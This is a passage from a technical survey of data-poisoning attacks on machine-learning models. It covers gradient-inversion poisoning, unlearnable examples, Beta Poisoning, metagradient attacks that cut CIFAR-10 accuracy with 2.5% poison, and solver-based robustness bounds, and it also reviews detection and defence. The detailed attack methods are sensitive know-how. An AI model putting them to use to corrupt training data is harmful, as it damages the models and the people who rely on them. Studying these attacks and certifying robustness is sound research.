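Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, give the attacker a way to keep harming the model during training. They start from attacks on distributed learning, where participants send gradients instead of data and a malicious participant can send any vector. They search for images whose training gradient approximates the harmful vector. Privacy researchers had used this technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private images from their gradients.

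Bouaziz and colleagues assume an unusually powerful attacker, which knows the model's current weights and update rule and adds newly made poison points to every training batch. It can't see the clean examples in the batch, so it estimates their gradients from other data of the same kind. The poison points must be valid images with valid labels, but they need not look natural. The amount of poison is given as a share of the total batch, so 1% means one poison point for every 99 clean ones.

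They tried three harmful gradients:

- The first reverses the average gradient of the batch, so that the learner climbs its own loss.
- The second makes the average perpendicular to the clean gradient, which should stall training.
- The third, called Little is Enough, takes the average clean gradient and shifts each coordinate by a chosen multiple of its standard deviation.

With 1% poison, the third attack made three of four runs diverge for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bouaziz and colleagues report that accuracy can fall to that of random guessing. The other two attacks slowed training slightly at most. This is unsurprising for the first attack, because one poison point can reverse the average of 99 clean gradients only if its gradient is more than 99 times as long as that average.

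The poisoned images only partly reproduce the harmful gradients. An image in this data set has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has weights, and many gradients can't come from any valid image. When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10% even with 1% poison, whether the learner used SGD or Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps. Poisoned images never did this to a learner that used Adam. With 20% poison, the learner's best validation accuracy fell only from 67% to 61–63%, although it took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of four.

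This contrast suggests that the attack succeeded by making SGD's steps extremely large, which Adam's rescaling prevents. The stand-in measures harm over only one update, and repeating it at every update compensates for that. The result therefore doesn't show that 1% poison, fixed before training begins, could reduce the same network to chance accuracy. Early stopping also limited the damage, because a learner that keeps its best weights can discard those from after the collapse.

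### Three ways to alter every training image

When data owners alter all their photographs to stop others from training on them, they usually change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use a fixed model with weights $\theta_c$, trained on clean data, and choose the changes $\delta_i$ that solve

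$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell(\theta_c;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

This applies the usual test-time attack on a trained model to its training images, each of which keeps its correct label. In a second version, the attacker minimises the fixed model's loss on a wrong label $g(y_i)$, where $g$ assigns a different wrong label to each class, as in error-specific attacks.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, do the opposite and solve

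$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

Huang and colleagues reasoned that a model has nothing to learn from an example whose loss is already close to zero. They alternate between a few training steps and a round of changes to the images until the model makes almost no training errors. The problem formally has two levels, but both minimise the same loss, so the attacker doesn't have to work out how the learner would respond.

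Fowl and colleagues compared these attacks with others by training new ResNet-18 networks on altered CIFAR-10 images.

| What the attacker does | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.56% |
| Adds random noise | 90.52% |
| Matches gradients for an indiscriminate goal | 53.67% |
| Trains a generator on an approximation of the two-level problem (DeepConfuse) | 31.10% |
| Lowers the training loss (unlearnable examples) | 19.85% |
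| Steers each image towards a chosen wrong class | 7.25% |
| Raises a fixed model's loss | 6.25% |

The last two attacks push accuracy below 10%, the score of a constant classifier, so the networks must have learned something systematically wrong. They also beat DeepConfuse and gradient matching, which approximate the two-level objective. An attacker with that objective could have chosen the same altered images, so the approximate searches must have missed much better attacks.

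The two best objectives perform very differently when there are more classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, raising the fixed model's loss reduced the learner's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while steering the fixed model's predictions towards chosen classes reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted changes push most images towards a few classes. Features of those classes would then appear in images with many different labels, so the learner would gain little by using them. The fixed model's loss is high in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether a pattern will mislead the learner or just be useless to it.

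The attack's success also depends on how thoroughly the attacker optimises. Huang and colleagues had found that raising a fixed model's loss did not stop networks from learning when each image had its own perturbation. They used 20 gradient steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the disagreement to this difference. The number of steps may not fully explain it, because Fowl and colleagues also made their perturbations robust to the random crops and flips that learners apply.

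### Why raising and lowering the loss both work

A linear example shows how opposite objectives can do similar harm. Suppose each image has 100 features, each with a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier weights all the features equally and misclassifies 15.9% of images. The attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3, in opposite directions for the two classes. The learner then trains on plenty of altered data.

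| Attacker's change | New averages in the first class | Error on altered images | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Raises the loss of the clean model | −0.2 | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Lowers the loss of a model with random weights | 0.4 for half the features, −0.2 for the rest | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| Lowers the loss of the clean model | 0.4 | below 0.01% | 15.9% |

All three changes make the training data easier to classify. Raising the clean model's loss replaces a weak pattern with a stronger one of the opposite sign, so the learner's predictions are inverted. Lowering a random model's loss adds a strong but arbitrary pattern that clean images lack. Lowering the clean model's loss only strengthens the real pattern and does no harm, so a low training loss by itself doesn't make an attack effective.

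Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found the same thing in real attacks. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. The classifiers fitted 100% of the perturbations from unlearnable examples and from steering towards chosen classes, and 91.5% of those that raise a fixed model's loss. On clean images, a linear classifier fitted only 49.9%.

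They then made linearly separable perturbations from random patterns, without using a model or the images. Networks trained on the perturbed images scored 13.54%. Making the patterns for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for either of the optimised attacks. Linear separability alone was not quite enough. The patterns also had to consist of small uniform patches, because otherwise random crops and flips let the network keep a high accuracy.

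Linear separability isn't necessary either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes an effective attack even though a logistic regression could fit only 39.58% of its perturbations. The shortcut may be simple for a convolutional network but not for a linear model. Still, most attacks produce linearly separable perturbations, which can make them detectable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes flagging data sets that a simple network fits too easily. A linear network can fit many altered data sets but only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10.

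Fowl and colleagues' networks also behaved as the shortcut account predicts. They fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but correctly classified only about 6% of the originals. When images of dogs had been perturbed towards the class "cat" but kept the label "dog", the network classified clean images of cats as dogs. Training instead on the labels the fixed model gave the altered images raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations contained real features of other classes. These networks' results don't fit Huang and colleagues' explanation that there is nothing left to learn.

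Adversarial training, in which the learner alters each image to raise the loss while it trains, is one possible defence. It increased accuracy on the class-steered images to 83.01%, below the 94.56% reached on clean images. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that adversarial training also defeats unlearnable examples, because the learner's changes can raise their loss again. The paper proposes that data owners minimise the adversarial training loss instead of the ordinary one.

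### When part of the data stays clean

These attacks lose nearly all their effect when the learner also has clean images of the same classes. Fowl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by leaving 10% to 80% of the images clean and altering the rest to raise a fixed model's loss.

| Clean share | Accuracy with the clean images alone | Accuracy with the altered images added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
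| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The first row has nine poison points for every clean one ($\varepsilon = 9$), and the altered images slightly improve the model. Yu and colleagues found much the same for unlearnable examples and for their synthetic patterns. This can count as a success for someone who wants to keep photographs from being useful, since the learner gains little from them, but it fails as an indiscriminate attack because discarding the altered images would not have improved the model.

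The shortcut account explains the failure. A network that relies only on the perturbation misclassifies the clean training images, so training forces it to learn the real features too. The one-level objectives have no term for this correction. Each of them predicted the damage well only because there were no clean images to cause the correction.

The protection still works if the clean images all belong to other classes. When Yu and colleagues added unlearnable noise to one class of CIFAR-10, networks recognised only 2.4% of clean images from that class, but 94.6% of those from the other classes. Fowl and colleagues reduced a face recogniser's accuracy on protected people from 86% to 8% by altering only those people's photographs.

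*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) says the main weakness of existing methods is that they must alter the whole training set, and adds that they offer no formal guarantee. *Beyond Full Poisoning* measured this weakness for seven attacks, most of them with a much larger limit of 25 brightness levels. Accuracy was between 8% and 22% when every CIFAR-10 image was altered, and between 86% and 94% when 20% of the images were clean.

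*Beyond Full Poisoning* responds by including the clean images in the attack and bringing back a target model. The attacker trains one model on clean images mixed with randomly mislabelled ones, and another on clean images mixed with altered ones. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the altered images to bring the second model's weights closer to the first's. Under the same limit, accuracy fell to 60% with 80% of the images altered and to 72% with 40% altered. When the limit was 8 levels, accuracy was still 91% with 80% altered, so the attack's success depends on larger, more visible changes. A learner who trains a separate model on each source of data can also identify the altered source, because the model trained on it performs very badly.

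### Beta Poisoning

For linear classifiers, the stand-in can be simpler still. Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, in *The Hammer and the Nut*, proposed Beta Poisoning in 2021, an attack that puts poison points labelled as one class where examples of the other class are most common. The data then stop being linearly separable. To find such a place, the attacker maximises an estimate of the density of the other class,

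$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

where $x_p$ is the poison point, the sum runs over the $n_t$ validation examples of that class, and $h$ is the average distance between them. The attacker builds $x_p$ as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts only the weights, which the team calls $\beta$. About 15 weights were enough for digits with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour photographs with 3,072 values. The attack needs neither the learner's training data nor a trained model.

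Cinà and colleagues tested it on pairs of classes from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 400 and 300 clean training images respectively. They compared it with the gradient attacks of Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines and of Demontis and colleagues on logistic regression. It did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularised. The table gives the time taken to make the poison points when they formed 20% of the total training set ($\varepsilon = 0.25$). The ranges cover two pairs of classes and two strengths of regularisation.

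| Learner and data | Gradient attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 123–168 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits | 261–460 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine, photographs | 40–116 seconds | about 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 1.8–4.9 hours | 7–9 seconds |

The density is a poor proxy for the true two-level objective. Cinà and colleagues plotted both for a two-feature example and found that the objective was highest in a corner away from most of the data, while the density was highest in the middle of a class. The one-weight example shows a similar mismatch. The density of the points labelled $+1$ peaks at $x = 1$, where five poison points produce a validation loss of 0.0091, compared with 0.840 at $x = 10$.

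The comparable damage on real images is therefore more informative about the gradient attacks than about the density. Those attacks could have chosen the same poison points, so if they had found the best ones, they would have reached at least as high a validation loss. Either they stopped at poor local maxima, or they found points that raised the loss further without causing more errors.

Beta Poisoning's simplicity also makes it easy to detect, because every poison point climbs towards the same peak. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that the poison points lie close together, near the average of the class opposite their label. One of their detectors flags points that are too close to their neighbours, and another flags points that are too close to the opposite class's average. On a pair of digits and a pair of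 CIFAR-10 classes, both detectors found every poison point and flagged no genuine ones. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, they still found 97% and 98% of the poison points.

These scores are probably optimistic, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance thresholds that gave the best accuracy on each data set. A defender who doesn't know which points are poisoned couldn't do that. They also leave open how well the detectors would work against an attacker who spreads the points out, accepting a lower density. Since density is only loosely related to damage, such an attacker might still do almost as much damage.

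## Keeping the objective and smoothing the learner

Target models, gradient matching and Beta Poisoning all replace the two-level objective, because attacks that directly maximized the validation loss had done badly. The fault may have been in the search rather than the objective. Those attacks used approximate hypergradients, and a deep network can respond so erratically to small changes in its training data that even an exact hypergradient gives a poor search direction. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) kept the validation loss, improved the search, and lowered a deep network's accuracy by 14 percentage points by poisoning 2.5% of the training data.

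There is some evidence that poor hypergradients alone can end a search early. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* includes a harmless two-level problem, in which the outer search gives less weight to mislabelled training examples to improve the trained model's results on validation data. With a linear model and small batches (the random samples of data used at each step), a search using conjugate gradients settled early at a worse result than one using KFAC. Both did better with larger batches, and the gap eventually closed. The team attributes this to unstable hypergradients in small batches. Someone who saw only the early stop could easily have mistaken it for a local optimum.

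### Repeating parts of training to save memory

Unrolling every training step gives the exact hypergradient, but the backward pass needs the weights and any running averages the optimiser keeps from each step. Standard automatic differentiation software also stores the intermediate results within each step, which Engstrom and colleagues say would take terabytes even for a network trained on handwritten digits. Storing only the weights and averages takes far less memory, but still too much for a large model.

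REPLAY stores a few training states and recovers the others by training again from an earlier saved state. The repeated training must match the original exactly, so the attacker fixes the order of the data and every other random choice. REPLAY then recovers earlier weights exactly, unlike back-gradient optimisation, which only approximates them. In the one-weight example, REPLAY would find the weight after four steps by restarting from the saved initial weight of 0 and taking those four steps again.

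For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY divides training into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then repeats the last segment, divides that into $k$ shorter segments, and continues until the saved states are consecutive. At that point it differentiates through them, deletes them and moves on to the segment before. At any time it holds about $k\log_k T$ states, and in total it does the work of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, plus the differentiation itself. For 4,096 steps, the choice of $k$ trades memory against time:

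| Method | States in memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Store every state | about 4,096 | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 64$ | 128 | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k = 16$ | 48 | 4 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 24 | 13 |

Differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the software for it is less optimised. Computing one hypergradient therefore takes noticeably longer than training a model once. But it gives the derivatives for every pixel of every poison point, because the validation loss is a single number. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the same kind of gradient to estimate how each training example affects a model's output on a test example. This requires a separate pass through training for every test example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these estimates predict the effect of removing training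 data almost perfectly.

### When an exact hypergradient is no help

REPLAY often returned infinite values when applied to ordinary training, and Engstrom and colleagues found the hypergradients generally useless for optimisation. They trace this to the shape of the attacker's objective.

Suppose the validation loss depends on the position $x$ of a poison point as $0.1x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Moving the point one unit to the right raises the loss by about 0.1, so the attacker should move right. But the slope is $0.1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9.9 and 10.1 and is negative almost half the time. The sine term, with an amplitude of only 0.01, also gives the function about 159 local maxima per unit of $x$. An attacker who computes the slope perfectly and takes small steps will stop at a nearby local maximum.

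In optimisation theory, a function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A step of $1/\beta$ times the gradient is then certain to improve the objective, unless the gradient is zero. Checking this for all possible training sets is infeasible, so Engstrom and colleagues check one direction. Let $f(z)$ be the validation loss after training on data $z$, $v$ a direction in which to change the data, and $h$ a small number. They estimate the slope by

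$$\Delta_f(z; v) = \frac{f(z+hv) - f(z)}{h}$$

and define metasmoothness as the rate at which this slope changes:

$$S_{h,v}(f; z) = \left|\frac{\Delta_f(z+hv; v) - \Delta_f(z; v)}{h}\right| .$$

A lower value means a smoother response. Computing it takes three training runs and no hypergradient, so errors in the differentiation can't affect it.

Because this number is hard to interpret and depends on the choice of loss, they also define an empirical version that looks at the trained weights. Let $a_i$ be the change in weight $i$ when the data move from $z$ to $z + hv$, and $b_i$ the change when they move on to $z + 2hv$. The score is

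$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i |a_i + b_i|\;\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\operatorname{sign}(b_i)}{\sum_i |a_i + b_i|} .$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and here a higher value means a smoother response. If three weights change by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02 in the first step and by 0.2, −0.2 and −0.06 in the second, the first two keep their direction and the third reverses. The net changes over both steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.04 in size, so the score is $(0.5 + 0.3 - 0.04)/0.84 \approx 0.90$.

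A high score doesn't rule out poor local maxima. For small enough $h$, the one-weight learner scores 1 at almost every position of the poison, yet an ascent can end at −0.49. The score measures how well the effect of one small step predicts the effect of the next.

Engstrom and colleagues measured it for ResNet-9, a small image network, by adding random noise to 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Standard training setups were not smooth. The changes they recommend are modest:

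- They make the network wider.
- They put batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a common average and spread, before each activation function instead of after it.
- They scale down the network's final outputs, by a factor of about ten.
- They replace max pooling with average pooling.

Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change in an image can switch which value is largest, while an average changes gradually. Batch size also affected the score. The smoothest setups were almost as accurate as the best ones, and gradient ascent changed the validation loss more on smoother setups. Koh and colleagues had applied a similar idea to support vector machines by computing gradients from a smoothed hinge loss.

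### An attack with 1,000 images

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker replaces 1,000 of the training images. Engstrom and colleagues report this as 2.5% of the training set, which is $\varepsilon \approx 0.026$ relative to the 39,000 clean images that remain.

The poison points start as the images they replace. In each round, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on reshuffled data and computes the hypergradient of the network's loss on a random sample of validation images. The attacker then moves every pixel of the poison images by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its hypergradient, and projects the images back into the valid range. The attack can also change labels, including to mixtures such as 60% cat and 40% dog.

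Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, nearly tripling the error rate. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on the clean images reaches 83%. Engstrom and colleagues also ran Gradient Canceling, which looks for data that make training stop at a bad model chosen in advance, but it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The attacker can't make a real learner adopt the smoother setup, so they also put the finished poison points into the training set of an ordinary version of the network. The attack was weaker there than on the smoother version, but it still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

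The result for Gradient Canceling is surprisingly low, because Lu and colleagues had reported a loss of 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison point be a valid image. This is probably part of the reason, but when Lu and colleagues imposed the same limit on handwritten digits, the attack kept about half its effect or more. The two teams also used different networks, and Gradient Canceling depends on a well-chosen target model, so less careful tuning may have weakened it. Lu and colleagues also optimised only the images and kept their labels. If the comparison did the same, some of the advantage of gradient ascent may come from being able to change labels.

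### What this implies about local maxima

The test on the ordinary learner shows that valid images existed that would lower its accuracy by ten points. At least in this setting, Gradient Canceling had a small effect because its search failed to find such images, so the small effect was not evidence that the network was robust.

The experiment is also evidence against a simple version of the local-maximum explanation. Unlike most gradient attacks, this ascent started from ordinary, correctly labelled images, yet it still made a lot of progress. If a deep network's validation loss had broad, poor maxima near the clean data, the ascent should have stopped at one.

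It is less clear which change improved the attack. Exact hypergradients alone were not enough, because they were mostly useless on ordinary training setups. Smoothing clearly helped, but nobody ran the attack with approximate hypergradients on the smoothed network, so exactness may matter less than it seems. Other features of the attack could also have helped. New random weights and new validation images in every round make the ascent noisy, which can carry it out of shallow maxima. Taking only the sign of the hypergradient keeps the steps large on a near-plateau, though in the one-weight example it would only speed up the run to the left, which doesn't help the attacker.

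The two explanations also overlap, because an erratic learner gives the attacker's objective many small local maxima, like the ripples in the sine example. Smoothing the learner removes these but leaves wide maxima, such as the one at −0.49 in the one-weight example, where the learner already responds smoothly.

The result also doesn't show that the validation loss is the best objective. The model had 78% accuracy on ten classes and was far from a constant classifier, so rewarding confident errors on a few images had not ruined the attack. But Engstrom and colleagues did not try inverted labels or the reversed cross-entropy with their hypergradients, and either might have done more damage.

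The experiments covered one data set, one small network and one poisoning fraction, and they don't establish an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The 78% may itself come from a local maximum. Even so, 1,000 images can do at least that much damage to this learner.

### Later work with exact hypergradients

No later attack appears to have repeated or beaten the CIFAR-10 result. Most follow-ups use the method to improve training data. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how recorded demonstrations affect a robot's performance after training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) adjusts how much each training example counts and differentiates through segments of a training run instead of the whole run. According to that paper, exact hypergradients are available for moderate-sized models and data sets.

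In the closest follow-up, *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to rewrite Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the rewrites would produce a chosen pattern in its weights. The hypergradient supplied the reward for each rewritten article. The experiment tests how precisely training data can control a model, rather than attacking the model's accuracy.

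Thrush and colleagues compared hypergradients taken through 1, 8 and 96 training steps. More steps helped slightly and made the results more stable. Only the 96-step version reproduced a pattern of 42 pixels perfectly, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. The optimiser mattered more. Hypergradients taken through Adam training worked, but those taken through plain stochastic gradient descent failed, even when GPT-2 was later trained with Adam. With a single step of plain gradient descent, the hypergradient reduces to a common approximation of influence functions that ignores the Hessian. These results support the view that crude hypergradients limited earlier searches, although they concern a different goal and a different kind of model.

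### Aiming at the worst nearby model

Even an exact hypergradient describes a single training run, so the poison may lose its effect when the real learner trains differently. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, respond by changing the objective. Their attacker wants the damage to persist if the trained weights shift slightly in the direction that is worst for the attack. For an attacker who maximises validation loss, this becomes

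$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho}\; L(D_{val}, \theta^* + v),$$

where $v$ is a shift in the weights and $\rho$ is the largest permitted size of the shift. Finding the worst shift exactly would be difficult, so He and colleagues approximate it with one gradient step of length $\rho$ and then improve the poison points against the shifted model.

In the one-weight example with $\rho = 0.05$, the new objective is zero whenever the learned weight is within 0.05 of the correct value of 1. This discourages fragile attacks and eliminates the poor maximum at $x = -0.49$, where the weight is 1.012. But the objective is also zero everywhere between $x = -1.68$ and $x = 0.63$, so an attacker who starts in that range has no gradient to follow.

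He and colleagues consider it too hard to attack deep networks indiscriminately with little poison, so they test their idea on attacks that alter much or all of the training set. They limit each change to 8 brightness levels and shift the weights by 0.05. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The network reaches 94.8% when trained on clean data.

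| Share of images altered | Lowering the training loss | The same with shifted weights | Raising a fixed model's loss | The same with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

The shift improves both attacks at every share of altered images, but they still fail when part of the data stays clean. With half the images altered, the learner loses less than five points of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues caused three times that loss by altering 2.5% of the images, though their attacker had no limit on how visible the pixel changes could be.

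The shift also makes the attack less dependent on how the learner trains. When all the images were altered to lower the training loss, adding the shift reduced the accuracy of VGG11, an older network, from 35.3% to 20.2%. The shift helped most against a learner that itself seeks weights whose training loss stays low when they change slightly, reducing accuracy from 28.9% to 11.3%. It helped much less against Mix-Up, which trains on blends of two images, reducing accuracy from 40.8% to 36.7%. The only evidence with little poison comes from attacks on chosen inputs. When He and colleagues added the shift to gradient matching and altered 1% of the images by up to 8 levels, the attack's success rate rose from 35% to 48%.

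## Telling a stalled attack from a learner that cannot be moved

A weak attack is evidence that a learner is robust only if much stronger attacks don't exist. Further searching might find such an attack, but it can't prove that none exists. The best attack found so far gives a lower bound on the possible damage. To show that little more damage is possible, an evaluator also needs an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack can do. The gap between the two bounds is usually given as a percentage of the lower one.

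In the one-weight example with $x$ between −10 and 10, the min-max attack gives an upper bound of 1.008 on the validation loss. An ascent that starts at −0.3 ends with a loss of 0.00015, so the search, the bound or both must be poor. An ascent that starts at 1 reaches 0.840, and the bound is 20% higher. No attack in that range does better, so this whole gap comes from the bound, which also counts the loss on the poison points. A small gap therefore proves that the search came close to the best attack, but a large gap may only mean that the bound is loose.

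### An exact reformulation for logistic regression

Costa and colleagues tried to compute both bounds for logistic regression by rewriting the attacker's problem for a global solver, a program that can prove that no better solution exists. Let $t = -m$ be the negated margin of a training point, which is positive when the model is wrong. The point's loss is $\phi(t) = \log(1+e^t)$, and the slope of this loss, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the learner's penalty is $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, its training loss has zero slope when

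$$2\lambda\,\theta = \sum_i \sigma(t_i)\, y_i x_i ,$$

where the sum runs over clean and poison points. This equation can replace the learner's minimisation without changing the problem, because the learner has exactly one minimum.

The S-shaped function $\sigma$ makes the equation hard for a global solver. Costa and colleagues replace each $\sigma(t_i)$ with a free number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and then add a constraint that forces it back to the right value. The constraint uses the convex conjugate of the loss, $\phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$, which satisfies

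$$\phi(t) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha t \;\ge\; 0,$$

with equality only if $\alpha = \sigma(t)$. At $t = 0$, for example, the left side is 0 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.37 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

Multiplying the zero-slope equation by $\theta$ gives $\sum_i \alpha_i t_i = -2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The left sides of the inequality, added over all points, therefore equal

$$\sum_i \left[\phi(t_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\right] + 2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

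which is a convex function. None of the added terms can be negative, so if the total is at most zero, each of them must be zero. One convex constraint thus replaces an S-shaped equation for every training point. The same substitution turns the loss on the clean data into a concave function of the new variables, which is easy to maximise.

The remaining difficulty is that some unknowns multiply each other. A poison point contributes $\alpha_k x_k$ to the zero-slope equation, and the solver has to find both factors. Costa and colleagues treat the product as a new variable, $h_k = \alpha_k x_k$, which makes the equation linear. The negated margin $t_k$ still has to match the point's features, which requires

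$$\alpha_k t_k = -y_k\,\theta^\top h_k .$$

Each poison point adds one product on the left and one per weight on the right. For the Spambase emails with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the total is 276 × 59, or about 16,000 products.

The solver encloses each product between straight lines, which makes the problem convex, and solves that problem to get an upper bound. Suppose $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and $v$ between −2 and 2. At $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$ the product $uv$ is 0, but the lines allow anything from −1 to 1. If the solver splits the range of $v$ at 0 and treats the halves separately, the lines in each half allow only 0 at that point. Repeated splitting lowers the upper bound, and the solver discards any part whose upper bound is below the value of the best attack it has found. This method is called spatial branch-and-bound, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of products.

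The lines need a finite range for every variable. The learner could always choose zero weights, which give a total loss of $N\log 2$ on $N$ training points. Costa and colleagues use this to show that the squared length of the weight vector is below $N\log 2/(2\lambda)$. With 1,656 emails and $\lambda = 1$, the length is below 24. The ranges of the other variables follow from this one.

### The gaps that remain

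Costa and colleagues gave the open-source solver SCIP an hour for each problem, using one split of each of their eight data sets at four poisoning fractions. They tried the original zero-slope equation and the reformulation, each with wider and narrower ranges for the variables. SCIP did not prove in any of the 128 runs that the attack it found was the best possible. The table gives the total loss on the clean training data for the best attack found in any run, along with the lowest upper bound and the gap.

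| Data set | Best attack, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Upper bound | Gap | Best attack, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% | 78.8 | 134.1 | 70% |
| Stock market direction | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% | 267.9 | 311.8 | 16% |
| Glass fragments | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9% | 38.3 | 49.0 | 28% |
| Universities (College) | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23% | 136.9 | 174.2 | 27% |
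| Orange juice brands | 150.4 | 180.4 | 20% | 189.3 | 249.1 | 32% |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% | 268.1 | 337.1 | 26% |
| Radar signals | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18% | 67.5 | 83.3 | 23% |
| Emails (Spambase) | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% | 998.7 | 1,122.1 | 12% |

SCIP never improved on the loss ceiling, which needs no solver, when given the original equation, but it did so in all 32 cases with the reformulation. For breast tumours with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this reduced the gap from 227% to 62%. The advantage shrank as the number of poison points grew.

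Narrowing the ranges hardly helped the reformulation. It cut the range of the clean points' margins to between 5% and 38% of its former width, but only the poison points make the reformulation non-convex, and each poison point's $\alpha_k$ could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Some of the gap probably comes from the upper bound rather than the search. On the glass fragment data with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all four versions found an attack with a loss of 33.37, and they agreed almost as closely on the data for universities, orange juice and radar signals. This agreement is only suggestive, because the same solver produced all the attacks.

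A small gap in loss can also leave the number of errors very uncertain. Each error adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss, so misclassifying all 1,380 clean Spambase emails requires a total loss of at least 956.5. The upper bound at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 967.4, so it doesn't rule out a filter that gets every one of them wrong, even though the gap is only 6%. For breast tumours, the upper bound of 73.8 allows errors on 106 of the 205 clean training points (52%), while the local attacks lowered test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. The small gap for the stock market is little evidence of robustness either, because the clean model's loss was already close to the ceiling.

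### Problems small enough to solve exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* puts the whole training run into one optimisation problem, with each weight update written as a set of equations. Binary variables record which points the attacker alters, which training points have a positive hinge loss and which test points the final model gets wrong. Branch-and-bound doesn't need a gradient, so the attacker can maximise the 0-1 error directly. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack, and no allowed attack can cause more error than the solver's upper bound.

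The experiments used only linear models. On 100 points from two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only if the attacker flipped at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100, and about 1.2 billion to choose six. On a regression task with 320 patients, the solver found the optimal way to alter 50 target values by up to 0.5 each to keep the training loss high throughout. The guarantees hold for one set of initial weights and one order of the data, so they do not cover a learner that shuffles its data differently.

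A test on 80 iris flowers, of which the attacker could replace eight, showed that the two bounds need to be improved separately. Narrowing the variables' ranges lowered the upper bound faster but had little effect on the best attack found. A local search that changed which flowers to replace and retrained the model each time quickly found stronger attacks.

Categorical features make the problem even harder. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) attacked linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, using data such as house prices, with both numerical and categorical features. A commercial solver found the optimal attack only with one poison point and at most two features of each type. With realistic data, it never got past its first relaxation of the problem.

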